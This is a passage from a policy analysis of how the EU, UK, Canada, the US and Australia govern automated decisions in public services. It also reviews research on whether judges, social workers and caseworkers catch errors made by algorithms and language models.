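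None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. Its AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules for benefits, courts and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028.

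Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as these delays, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for detecting bias and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. None of them changes the oversight duty. Despite a proposal to make it voluntary, legislators also kept a requirement that organisations make an effort to promote AI literacy among their staff.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

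A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, still a proposal, would amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reframing Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed. It also proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, while human intervention became a formality. The new wording would keep the three exceptions, but courts would have less reason to read them narrowly if the text started from a permission rather than a prohibition.

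The member states' first draft removed the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a compromise that would keep the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The Commission's point about contracts remained in the preamble. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

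That clarification would help banks more than welfare offices, because public bodies seldom rely on the contract exception. It could matter in marginal cases, such as when a city-owned housing company uses software to choose its tenants.

The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. Article 22 applies in its original form until a deal takes effect.

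### What Britain now permits

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the regulator describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The EU's member states resisted the same change. The new British rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

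The test for whether a decision is solely automated has changed less than the consequences of meeting it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. The regulator's guidance had long required that involvement to be active and not a rubber stamp, so the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* treats the Act's test as a clarification of an existing idea.

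The ICO's draft guidance is nevertheless fairly strict about what counts as meaningful human involvement. Designing the system is not enough, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person. Entering the data is not enough either if the system then makes the decision. An HR manager who reviews clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved. An organisation must also consider how far a decision depends on profiling, since reviewers often find profiles hard to explain or challenge. It should also record what the human did.

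By these standards, the caseworker with two minutes for each file would probably not count. In the EU that finding could make the decision unlawful. In Britain it would mainly mean that the welfare office had to provide safeguards:

| | EU | UK since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Software alone stops a benefit, without using health data** | Unlawful unless a law authorises it and protects the claimant | Generally lawful, with an ordinary legal basis and the safeguards |
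| **Software alone stops a benefit, using health data** | Needs explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest | Still restricted; a public body would usually need legal authority and a substantial public interest |
| **When a person must look at the case** | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | When the claimant asks |

A British office may therefore now find it cheaper to admit that its decisions are solely automated, and offer a proper review on request, than to pay staff to glance at every file. The change is probably larger for companies than for public bodies, which still need a basis in law for what they do and often handle health data. No organisation may justify an automated decision by relying on a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved purpose that it can otherwise use without weighing the effect on people's rights.

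The rules for the police are looser in two ways. Under the provisions on *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal effect makes a police decision significant only if it is adverse. The police may also withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

The Act also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to require more of reviewers or to declare that a brief look is enough.

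In July 2026 the ICO expected to publish its final guidance in winter 2026. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) reports that the regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. It will take that code into account when it enforces the law. To prepare the code, it asked in October for evidence about AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists automated decision-making as one of the six themes in the ICO's document. Agents make the test of meaningful involvement harder to apply, because a person who approves an agent's last step may know little about its earlier choices.

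### Is a right to challenge enough?

The best argument for the British approach is that compulsory human checks can waste staff time. If an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a month and spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take 333 hours, and two minutes is too short to find most mistakes. If the agency reviewed only challenged decisions, and 300 people challenged theirs, it could spend more than an hour on each in the same total time. Those reviewers would also know what the person thought was wrong, unlike the caseworker with the fraud scores.

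In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO expects its guidance to give organisations more certainty and individuals stronger protection. But it also acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

If 800 of the agency's 10,000 decisions are wrong, at least 500 errors will stand even if all 300 challenges are justified. The people who do not challenge are probably not a random group. Some will have moved house, like Amato, or stopped using an online account, like many of the people Michigan accused of fraud. Others may not understand the letter or may assume that the computer must be right. EDRi's objection to the Commission's proposal also applies to the British law, because an agency can offer human intervention in every letter and rarely have to provide it.

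Someone must also enforce the right to challenge a decision when the agency's own review fails. In June 2026, critics accused Britain's data regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). Claimants can still go to court, but few people will do so over a few weeks of housing benefit.

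The British rule therefore seems reasonable for decisions that people are sure to notice and an agency can easily reverse, such as a refused parking permit. It is much harder to defend when a benefit stops before the claimant can reply. The safeguards may eventually return the money, but the claimant still has to pay rent in the meantime.

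## What do governments in North America and Australia require of their agencies?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to first estimate how much harm a decision could do. That estimate determines how much of the work they may leave to software. European and British data protection law, by contrast, is mostly concerned with whether a human took part in a decision. The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada.

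Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems where an officer makes the final decision. A welfare office therefore cannot avoid the Canadian rules by having a caseworker approve every result, as it might try to do under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR.

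### How Canada sorts systems into four levels

At the start of a project, the department fills in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. They cover such things as the data the system uses and the effects of its decisions on people's rights, health and income. The share of those points that a system scores sets its level. The human roles and approvals below come from the directive's 2023 text:

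| Level | Share of risk points | Human role in each decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None required | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | None required | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | A person takes part at specific points and makes the final decision | The department's top civil servant |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | Same as level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

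The 2023 text did not define what a person had to do at those "specific human intervention points", so an officer who opened the file once and signed at the end might have satisfied it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, proposed stricter rules. At levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and could override them. Departments would also record overrides at every level and use them to find faults. The final amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. According to the current questionnaire, human involvement still increases with the level.

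Whether a person has to make the decision therefore depends on whether the system is at level II or level III, and a department can lower the level from III to II without reducing the harm a wrong decision would do. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, ask how the department manages the risks, such as by consulting people or checking its data. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may take 15% off its risk score. Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for managing the risks, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II. The precautions may well make mistakes rarer, but they do not reduce the harm to someone who wrongly loses a benefit.

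The weighting of the questions has a similar effect, since the severity of a decision is not enough on its own to require a human decision-maker. The section on impact carries at most 52 points, the section on the type of decision 8 and the section on data 55. A system with the highest score for both impact and type of decision would have only 36% of the points and need no human decision-maker, unless it also scored on its data, its algorithm or the way the project was set up. Most systems with serious effects probably would score on their data, since they tend to use personal data.

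Departments also answer the questions about their own systems. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that has never studied how long a wrong refusal affects people can therefore score lower on that question than one that studied it and found lasting harm. The main protection against this is that departments must complete the questionnaire again before launch and publish the results. From level II upwards, the 2023 text also requires them to publish an expert review or a summary of it.

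### Why a visa system is only level II

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses statistical models to sort applications for visitor visas. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, the models also approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications. An officer then decides whether the applicant may be admitted to Canada and makes the final decision. According to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, the department's assessment, published in January 2022, put the system at level II.

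Under Level II, IRCC could have automated the whole decision, but it chose not to for these visas. The government told Parliament in June 2023 that only an officer can refuse an application, according to openparliament.ca. Officers can also overturn the models' eligibility findings. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two other programmes, electronic travel authorisations and an emergency scheme for Ukrainians, in which software gives some applicants final approval with no officer involved.

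Automating approvals but not refusals is a sensible way to save staff time, because a mistaken approval does not harm the applicant and spares them the wait for an officer. But this approach does not protect the applicants whose files are left for an officer. The officer may be warier of a file because the software did not approve it.

The claim that the effects are only moderate is also debatable. A refusal can look reversible because the visitor can usually apply again, but a second application does not help someone who has already missed a parent's funeral. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the visa system's impact assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. It found that waiting and uncertainty harmed applicants in ways the assessment did not capture, and that applicants tried to work out the decision criteria from one another's experiences. People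 who post on Reddit about their visas are probably more frustrated than most applicants, and they cannot tell which delays the models caused. Still, the study identifies harms that a questionnaire filled in by the department is likely to miss.

Chinook, IRCC's best-known tool, is much simpler. Developed by the department in 2018, it displays the details of many applications in a spreadsheet and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. IRCC says Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions. Officers can open the full application alongside the spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet makes it easier to decide without doing so, especially for an officer with a long queue.

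### How the Federal Court treats officers' software

Several people whose applications failed have asked Canada's Federal Court to find that Chinook made the process unfair. The first important ruling concerned Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused him the permit in March 2022. Haghshenas argued that AI, in the form of Chinook, had made the decision.

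In *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court (2023) rejected that argument. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision. He also accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which conflicts with IRCC's description of Chinook. He held that a court should examine the decision and the record to decide whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". The officer had discussed the business plan in some detail in the notes, pointing out, for example, that it predicted a first-year profit of more than C$540,000 without evidence of any clients, and that it budgeted for an office but not a warehouse.

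Fatemah Mehrara got a better result in 2024. She had trained as a chemical engineer and run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and she applied to study management in Canada so that she could run one again. The officer saw no logical progression in this plan and refused her application. The Federal Court (2024) set the refusal aside because the officer had not answered her explanation of the progression, not because of her complaints about the software.

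Mehrara and her son also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that the officer had considered all the evidence. Justice Battista kept the presumption because he thought it would not be hard to rebut where important evidence was missing from the officer's reasons. The applicants had estimated how little time the officer could have spent on their applications, but the judge found that the estimate relied on untested assumptions. They could not get better evidence from Chinook because IRCC does not keep some of the material Chinook generates.

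Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, report that Justice Battista cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice, particularly where it includes indicators of risk. But he decided that the court did not need it in this case. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the ruling entitles people to know "not much at all" about the use of AI in their cases.

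In August 2025 the court heard from Imran Ilyas, a Pakistani businessman who had been refused permission to visit Canada to research the market for education services. The officer wrote only a few sentences of notes, and the only specific criticism was that his business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated". Three entries in his file had the same timestamp, 4:47:48 pm, and Ilyas argued that Chinook had probably decided the case without a human. The Federal Court (2025) found no evidence for this, and the file did contain an officer's identification number. But Justice Thorne set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained what was wrong with the documents Ilyas had sent. The government's lawyer suggested a plausible explanation at the hearing, but the judge refused to consider it because the officer had not given it. A different officer must now decide the application.

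Other rulings follow the same pattern. In *Raja*, as described by Karas and Asadi, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Khosravi*, the court set aside a refusal in which the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The court warned that a tool could give officers a truncated view of an application, but it did not find that Chinook had caused this mistake.

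The Canadian approach avoids a difficulty with India's "iota" rule because a small error produced by software does not void an otherwise well-reasoned decision. Applicants also do not have to prove how the software works. Ilyas, for example, won without showing what had happened at 4:47 pm.

However, it treats poor reasons as the main sign that an officer did not read the file, and that sign is becoming less reliable. Chinook's stock phrases were easy to recognise. A language model could have written Mehrara a refusal that plausibly addressed her chemistry degree, her workshop and the pandemic, even if the officer had never opened her application. The court would probably have found those reasons adequate. To show that nobody had considered her case, she would have needed the kind of working records that IRCC deletes.

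### High-impact AI in American federal agencies

The United States government uses one category where Canada uses four levels. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). The memorandum's single category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety.

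ML Strategies describes high-impact AI under the memorandum as AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions on matters such as civil rights, safety, and access to housing, credit or employment. A federal office that refused rent assistance because of a fraud score would be using high-impact AI. A tool like Chinook is harder to classify. If an official reads only a summary of an application and then refuses it, the summary is in practice the basis for the decision, but the agency may regard the summary as a convenience.

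US federal agencies must test high-impact AI systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and provide human oversight. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* describes the oversight duty as training staff and setting up safeguards so that people can intervene. This duty resembles Article 14 of the EU's AI Act but is weaker than Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision at impact levels III and IV.

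The memorandum also requires agencies to offer a remedy or an appeal to people affected by decisions made with AI. Like the British right to a review on request, this helps someone who has lost rent assistance only if they notice the mistake and complain. But the memorandum also requires agencies to pause or stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements.

An agency can avoid this by granting a waiver, which it must report to OMB and disclose publicly with a justification. This is more open than India's draft court rules, under which the parties might never see the reasons for a waiver. But an American waiver can cover a whole system, and therefore thousands of decisions, whereas the Indian waiver concerns the checking of particular outputs.

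Agencies had 365 days from the date of the memorandum to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, which makes the deadline 3 April 2026. They must also publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them certify that some uses of ordinary commercial software exist instead of listing each one, but they must report every high-impact use separately.

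Agencies can draw this distinction only if they know how their staff use general-purpose tools. If an agency buys an office chatbot for writing emails and a caseworker starts using it to draft refusals of rent assistance, that may be a high-impact use, but the public list will not show it unless someone tells the person who compiles it. The Indian tax officers who cited non-existent judgments used AI in a similarly informal way.

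The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals or the Michigan system that accused people of fraud. State agencies depend on their own legislatures for such rules. Michigan's 2016 law is narrower than the federal memorandum but specifies much more exactly what an employee must examine before the agency imposes a fraud penalty. An unemployed worker can cite that requirement in an appeal and ask what evidence the employee examined.

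### Australia after Robodebt

Australian social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats those decisions as the department head's own. A benefit decision is therefore not invalid merely because no person saw it. The Robodebt debts were unlawful because they relied on averaged income, not because they were automated.

Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under its proposals, people affected by a decision would have a clear way to seek a review. Departments would explain in plain language how they use automation and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department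 began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

None of these measures would require an officer to check each decision in advance. But they are better suited to the fault in Robodebt than such a check, because an independent expert with access to the business rules would examine the formula itself rather than one debt at a time.

### Who can enforce these duties?

In the 2023 text of Canada's directive, a breach could lead to measures against the department or the officials responsible, but applicants got no new right to sue. Ilyas won under the ordinary law on unreasonable decisions, and the judgment in his case does not mention the directive. The instruments also differ in who checks the agency and in what happens to a decision that nobody checked:

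| Instrument | Who oversees compliance | What follows if nobody checked a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | A court can set the decision aside if the reasons are inadequate; a breach of the directive alone is probably not enough |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | OMB and the agency itself | The agency may have to stop using the system; the person affected must use the agency's appeal process or some other law |
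| Michigan's 2016 law | Whoever hears the claimant's appeal | The agency has no power to impose the fraud penalty |
| Australian social security law | Review bodies and courts, if the claimant complains | The decision can still be valid if the evidence and the law support it |

Only the Michigan law makes the human check a condition of the agency's power to act. This is possible because the law covers one kind of decision, so the legislature could specify what the employee must look at. It would be difficult to write an equally exact condition for every federal department in Canada, where the directive covers any software-assisted decision, from a national park parking permit to a refusal of refugee status.

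Executive rules are easier to update than statutes. The Canadian government has amended its directive three times since 2019, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, without passing a statute. A government under pressure to clear a backlog of visas could weaken the directive in the same way.

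## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Most of the rules described so far depend on reviewers noticing when an AI output is wrong. Studies of judges, police officers, social workers, recruiters and benefits advisers mostly find that reviewers accept many wrong outputs, and that when they override a system, its output was often correct. Reviewers do better when they have relevant information that the system lacks.

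Green, who surveyed 41 oversight policies in 2022, also reviewed the research on whether people could do what those policies required. The vast majority of it suggested they could not. People were bad at telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, so they ignored good advice and followed bad advice. An algorithm could still improve their predictions overall, but they typically departed from its advice in the wrong cases. Almost all of this research concerns scores and predictions, and predates the use of language models in government.

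Field studies examine real decisions, but researchers can rarely be sure which ones were right. Researchers know the right answers in laboratory experiments, but participants' mistakes don't send anyone to jail or stop anyone's benefits.

### Police officers and bail judges

Police officers in London had to judge whether matches from a live facial recognition system were correct. According to Green, Fussey and Murray found in 2020 that the officers believed three times as many matches as were correct. But the European units that review airline passenger data rejected most of their matches, so reviewers do not always defer to the system. These units may have an easier task, since they can compare a traveller's details with a police file, while an officer in the street has to compare two faces.

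American judges often override risk scores, but not necessarily for good reasons. Kentucky's pretrial tool gave each defendant up to 24 points. From March 2011 to July 2013, a score of 5 or less meant low risk and 6 to 13 meant moderate risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Under state law, defendants in both groups were supposed to be released without cash bail. A judge could override this rule but had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal.

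Judges had to give a reason for overriding a score, but Albright's 2019 study of the state found that they were still more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black (reported in The Intercept, 2020). Megan Stevenson, who studies these tools, told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones.

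Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether bail judges made decisions more accurate by overriding an algorithm's recommendations. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city, using data that start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Judges there see a score and a recommendation to release or detain. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. Researchers can therefore count an override as a mistake if it leads to more misconduct.

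Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so when a strict judge detains a group of defendants, a lenient colleague will have released similar people. The researchers used those people's records to estimate how the detained group would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 70 it rated safest.

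On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by deciding at random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges were about as experienced as their colleagues and overrode the tool about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, which were not among the algorithm's inputs. The weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

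These results come from one city and depend on how well the lenient judges' cases represent the missing ones. But they give reason not to judge reviewers by their override rates alone, because the city's best and worst judges had similar rates.

### Is an override always a mistake?

Sentencing judges have more goals than bail judges, which makes their overrides harder to assess. Virginia introduced risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, so the scores influenced judges. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of all the offenders the tool recommended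 for one.

The researchers found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. One reason was judges' leniency with young defendants, who tend to get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. The tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. If the judges had followed it fully, the increase would have been 15 points.

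This leniency would count as a series of errors by the measure that Angelova and colleagues used. But judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame, and the score doesn't measure blame. In the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have put fewer people behind bars but lengthened young people's sentences. Reoffending figures can't determine whether that would be an improvement, because the answer depends on the purpose of punishment.

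Other overrides in Virginia are harder to defend. Racial disparities did not measurably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. This was partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

### Social workers who improved on a score

The strongest evidence in favour of human discretion comes from child protection. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers in an American county go through new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and choose which families to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and investigate about 30% of them.

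*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial conducted there with a sample of 4,681. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a tool that scored the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home, on a scale from 1 to 20. For the other families, the teams worked as before. Using the tool was voluntary, and the teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

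Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams also did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score, by summarising a family's history with the agency, left the teams freer to discuss recent changes in the family. The social workers also had the caller's description of the present danger, which the algorithm did not use.

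Grimon and Mills also estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams that used it. This finding is less certain because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, which the county could not legally or practically allow. One of the tool's developers also helps lead the research programme that includes the trial. The trial measured whether a score helps social workers, not how many wrong scores they catch.

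De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) addressed that question more directly. They found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the errors made by a similar tool, as Green acknowledges. An earlier trial by Imai and colleagues (2023) is less informative because it covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

The bail judges also had information that their algorithm lacked, but most of them used it badly. The social workers may have done better because they decided in groups, where others could challenge one person's hunch. They also knew what went into the score, so they could tell which facts the score omitted.

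### Overseers of a biased system

The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an online experiment in mid-2023 with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time.

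About a third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. Participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well, and most would have earned more by always following the system.

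The researchers told participants in the generic group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, but these participants were just as likely to follow it as those who had the fair system. Participants without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those with the fair system and became a preference for men among those with the generic one. The Joint Research Centre concludes in its summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

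Even when the system clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The system's bias still affected their choices, though an agency might mistake the low agreement for independent judgment. Participants also overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues cite similar earlier research, including work on public-sector decisions by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in which people relied on AI depending on whether it supported what they already believed.

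The experiment tested a common safeguard, which is to warn reviewers about a system's bias and leave the rest to them. The safeguard failed, though the setting was not much like deciding a benefit claim. Participants chose between strangers in an online game, with no file to read and nobody to question, and they did not face the legal consequences that a caseworker can face for discriminating.

### Benefits caseworkers and a chatbot

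Newer experiments test people who check a language model's answers. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. One question was whether a retired client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Two experts had confirmed the answer to every question.

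A control group saw only the questions. The others also saw a suggested answer from what looked like a chatbot, though the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong. The caseworkers scored as follows:

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
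| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The chatbot's suggestions clearly helped, but caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the questions wrong because they rejected many correct suggestions. When the chatbot was at least 80% accurate, caseworkers would have scored higher by copying its answers.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On 35 harder-than-average questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion, caseworkers answered 38% correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers therefore gave wrong answers to questions they would probably have got right on their own.

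Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They spent a median of 37 seconds on each question with a suggestion and 38 seconds on each one without, so they seem to have spent no extra time checking the suggestions.

The researchers asked participants not to use Google or any other tool, so the experiment measured how well people check an answer from memory. The Indian courts require stronger verification than that, and a caseworker with the policy manual open would probably have caught more errors. The groups were also small, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept those participants in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

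Still, checking from memory is probably common. An officer with twenty drafts to approve in a morning will look up the statements that seem doubtful and trust the rest. The caseworkers' results suggest that officers are poor judges of which statements need checking.

### Why reviewers go along with wrong outputs

Green explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a benefits officer might never look for a missing payslip because the draft does not mention one. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows the system's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output.

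Reviewers miss errors partly because checking takes effort. People are especially likely to skip it when they have a lot to think about, according to research discussed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Language models may make this worse because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, whereas a risk score with no explanation leaves the reviewer wondering how it was reached.

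Several of the studies in Green's review found that explanations led people to trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, and didn't help them find mistakes. In one study, trust rose although the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

Reviewers also become less careful after an AI has performed well. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. Direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that when the chatbot in this study later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. If the same happens in government offices, an agency that tests its reviewers in the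 first week may get a reassuring result that no longer holds after six months of good AI drafts.

As errors become rarer, reviewers also come to expect none and have less reason to stay alert. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns managers that motivating people to be vigilant costs more as a system's error rate falls. In an older experiment, recruiters who used a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, with most of the gain coming from the more experienced ones. Dell'Acqua concluded in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that the best combined results from people and AI may require a worse AI. Agencies are unlikely to choose a worse tool, but the finding suggests that it is hard to keep reviewers attentive when the tool is accurate.

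Fear of blame can matter as much as inattention. Suppose a judge releases someone whom the tool rated high risk, and that person then commits a robbery. Reporters will ask why the judge ignored the warning. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this mathematically, treating a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are penalized for departing from.

The same pressure can work in a defendant's favour. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because the judge could share the blame if something went wrong. Virginia introduced risk scores for sex offenders to allow longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges who wanted to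 be lenient similar protection from blame.

Reviewers may also be given an unreasonable task. Agencies often adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that this is harder than making the prediction unaided, because the reviewer has to judge a result that is usually better than their own and often hard to understand. This argument applies less to a language model that drafts orders, since an experienced tax officer may well know more than the model about the firm and the local case law.

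People who rely heavily on AI also seem to work differently from those who don't. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded how people used the mouse and keyboard while working with a language model whose answers contained planted false information. Those who avoided the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the answer and then work more independently. Those who accepted it kept going back to the model's answer. This suggests that it matters whether an officer reads the file or the AI draft first, although a correlation can't prove that reading the file first would make a careless officer more careful.

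### Why is an invented citation easier to catch than an omission?

The caseworkers considered the suggestions but misjudged them, whereas the Indian tax officers cited judgments that they could have found to be false within minutes, so they had either not checked or ignored what they found. Requiring people to check should largely prevent mistakes like the officers' but may do little to prevent mistakes like the caseworkers'.

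Looking up a citation is easy. The database is independent of the language model and normally gives a clear answer, and a junior clerk can use it as well as a judge can. But people still fail to do it. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed invented cases and quotations from ChatGPT. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

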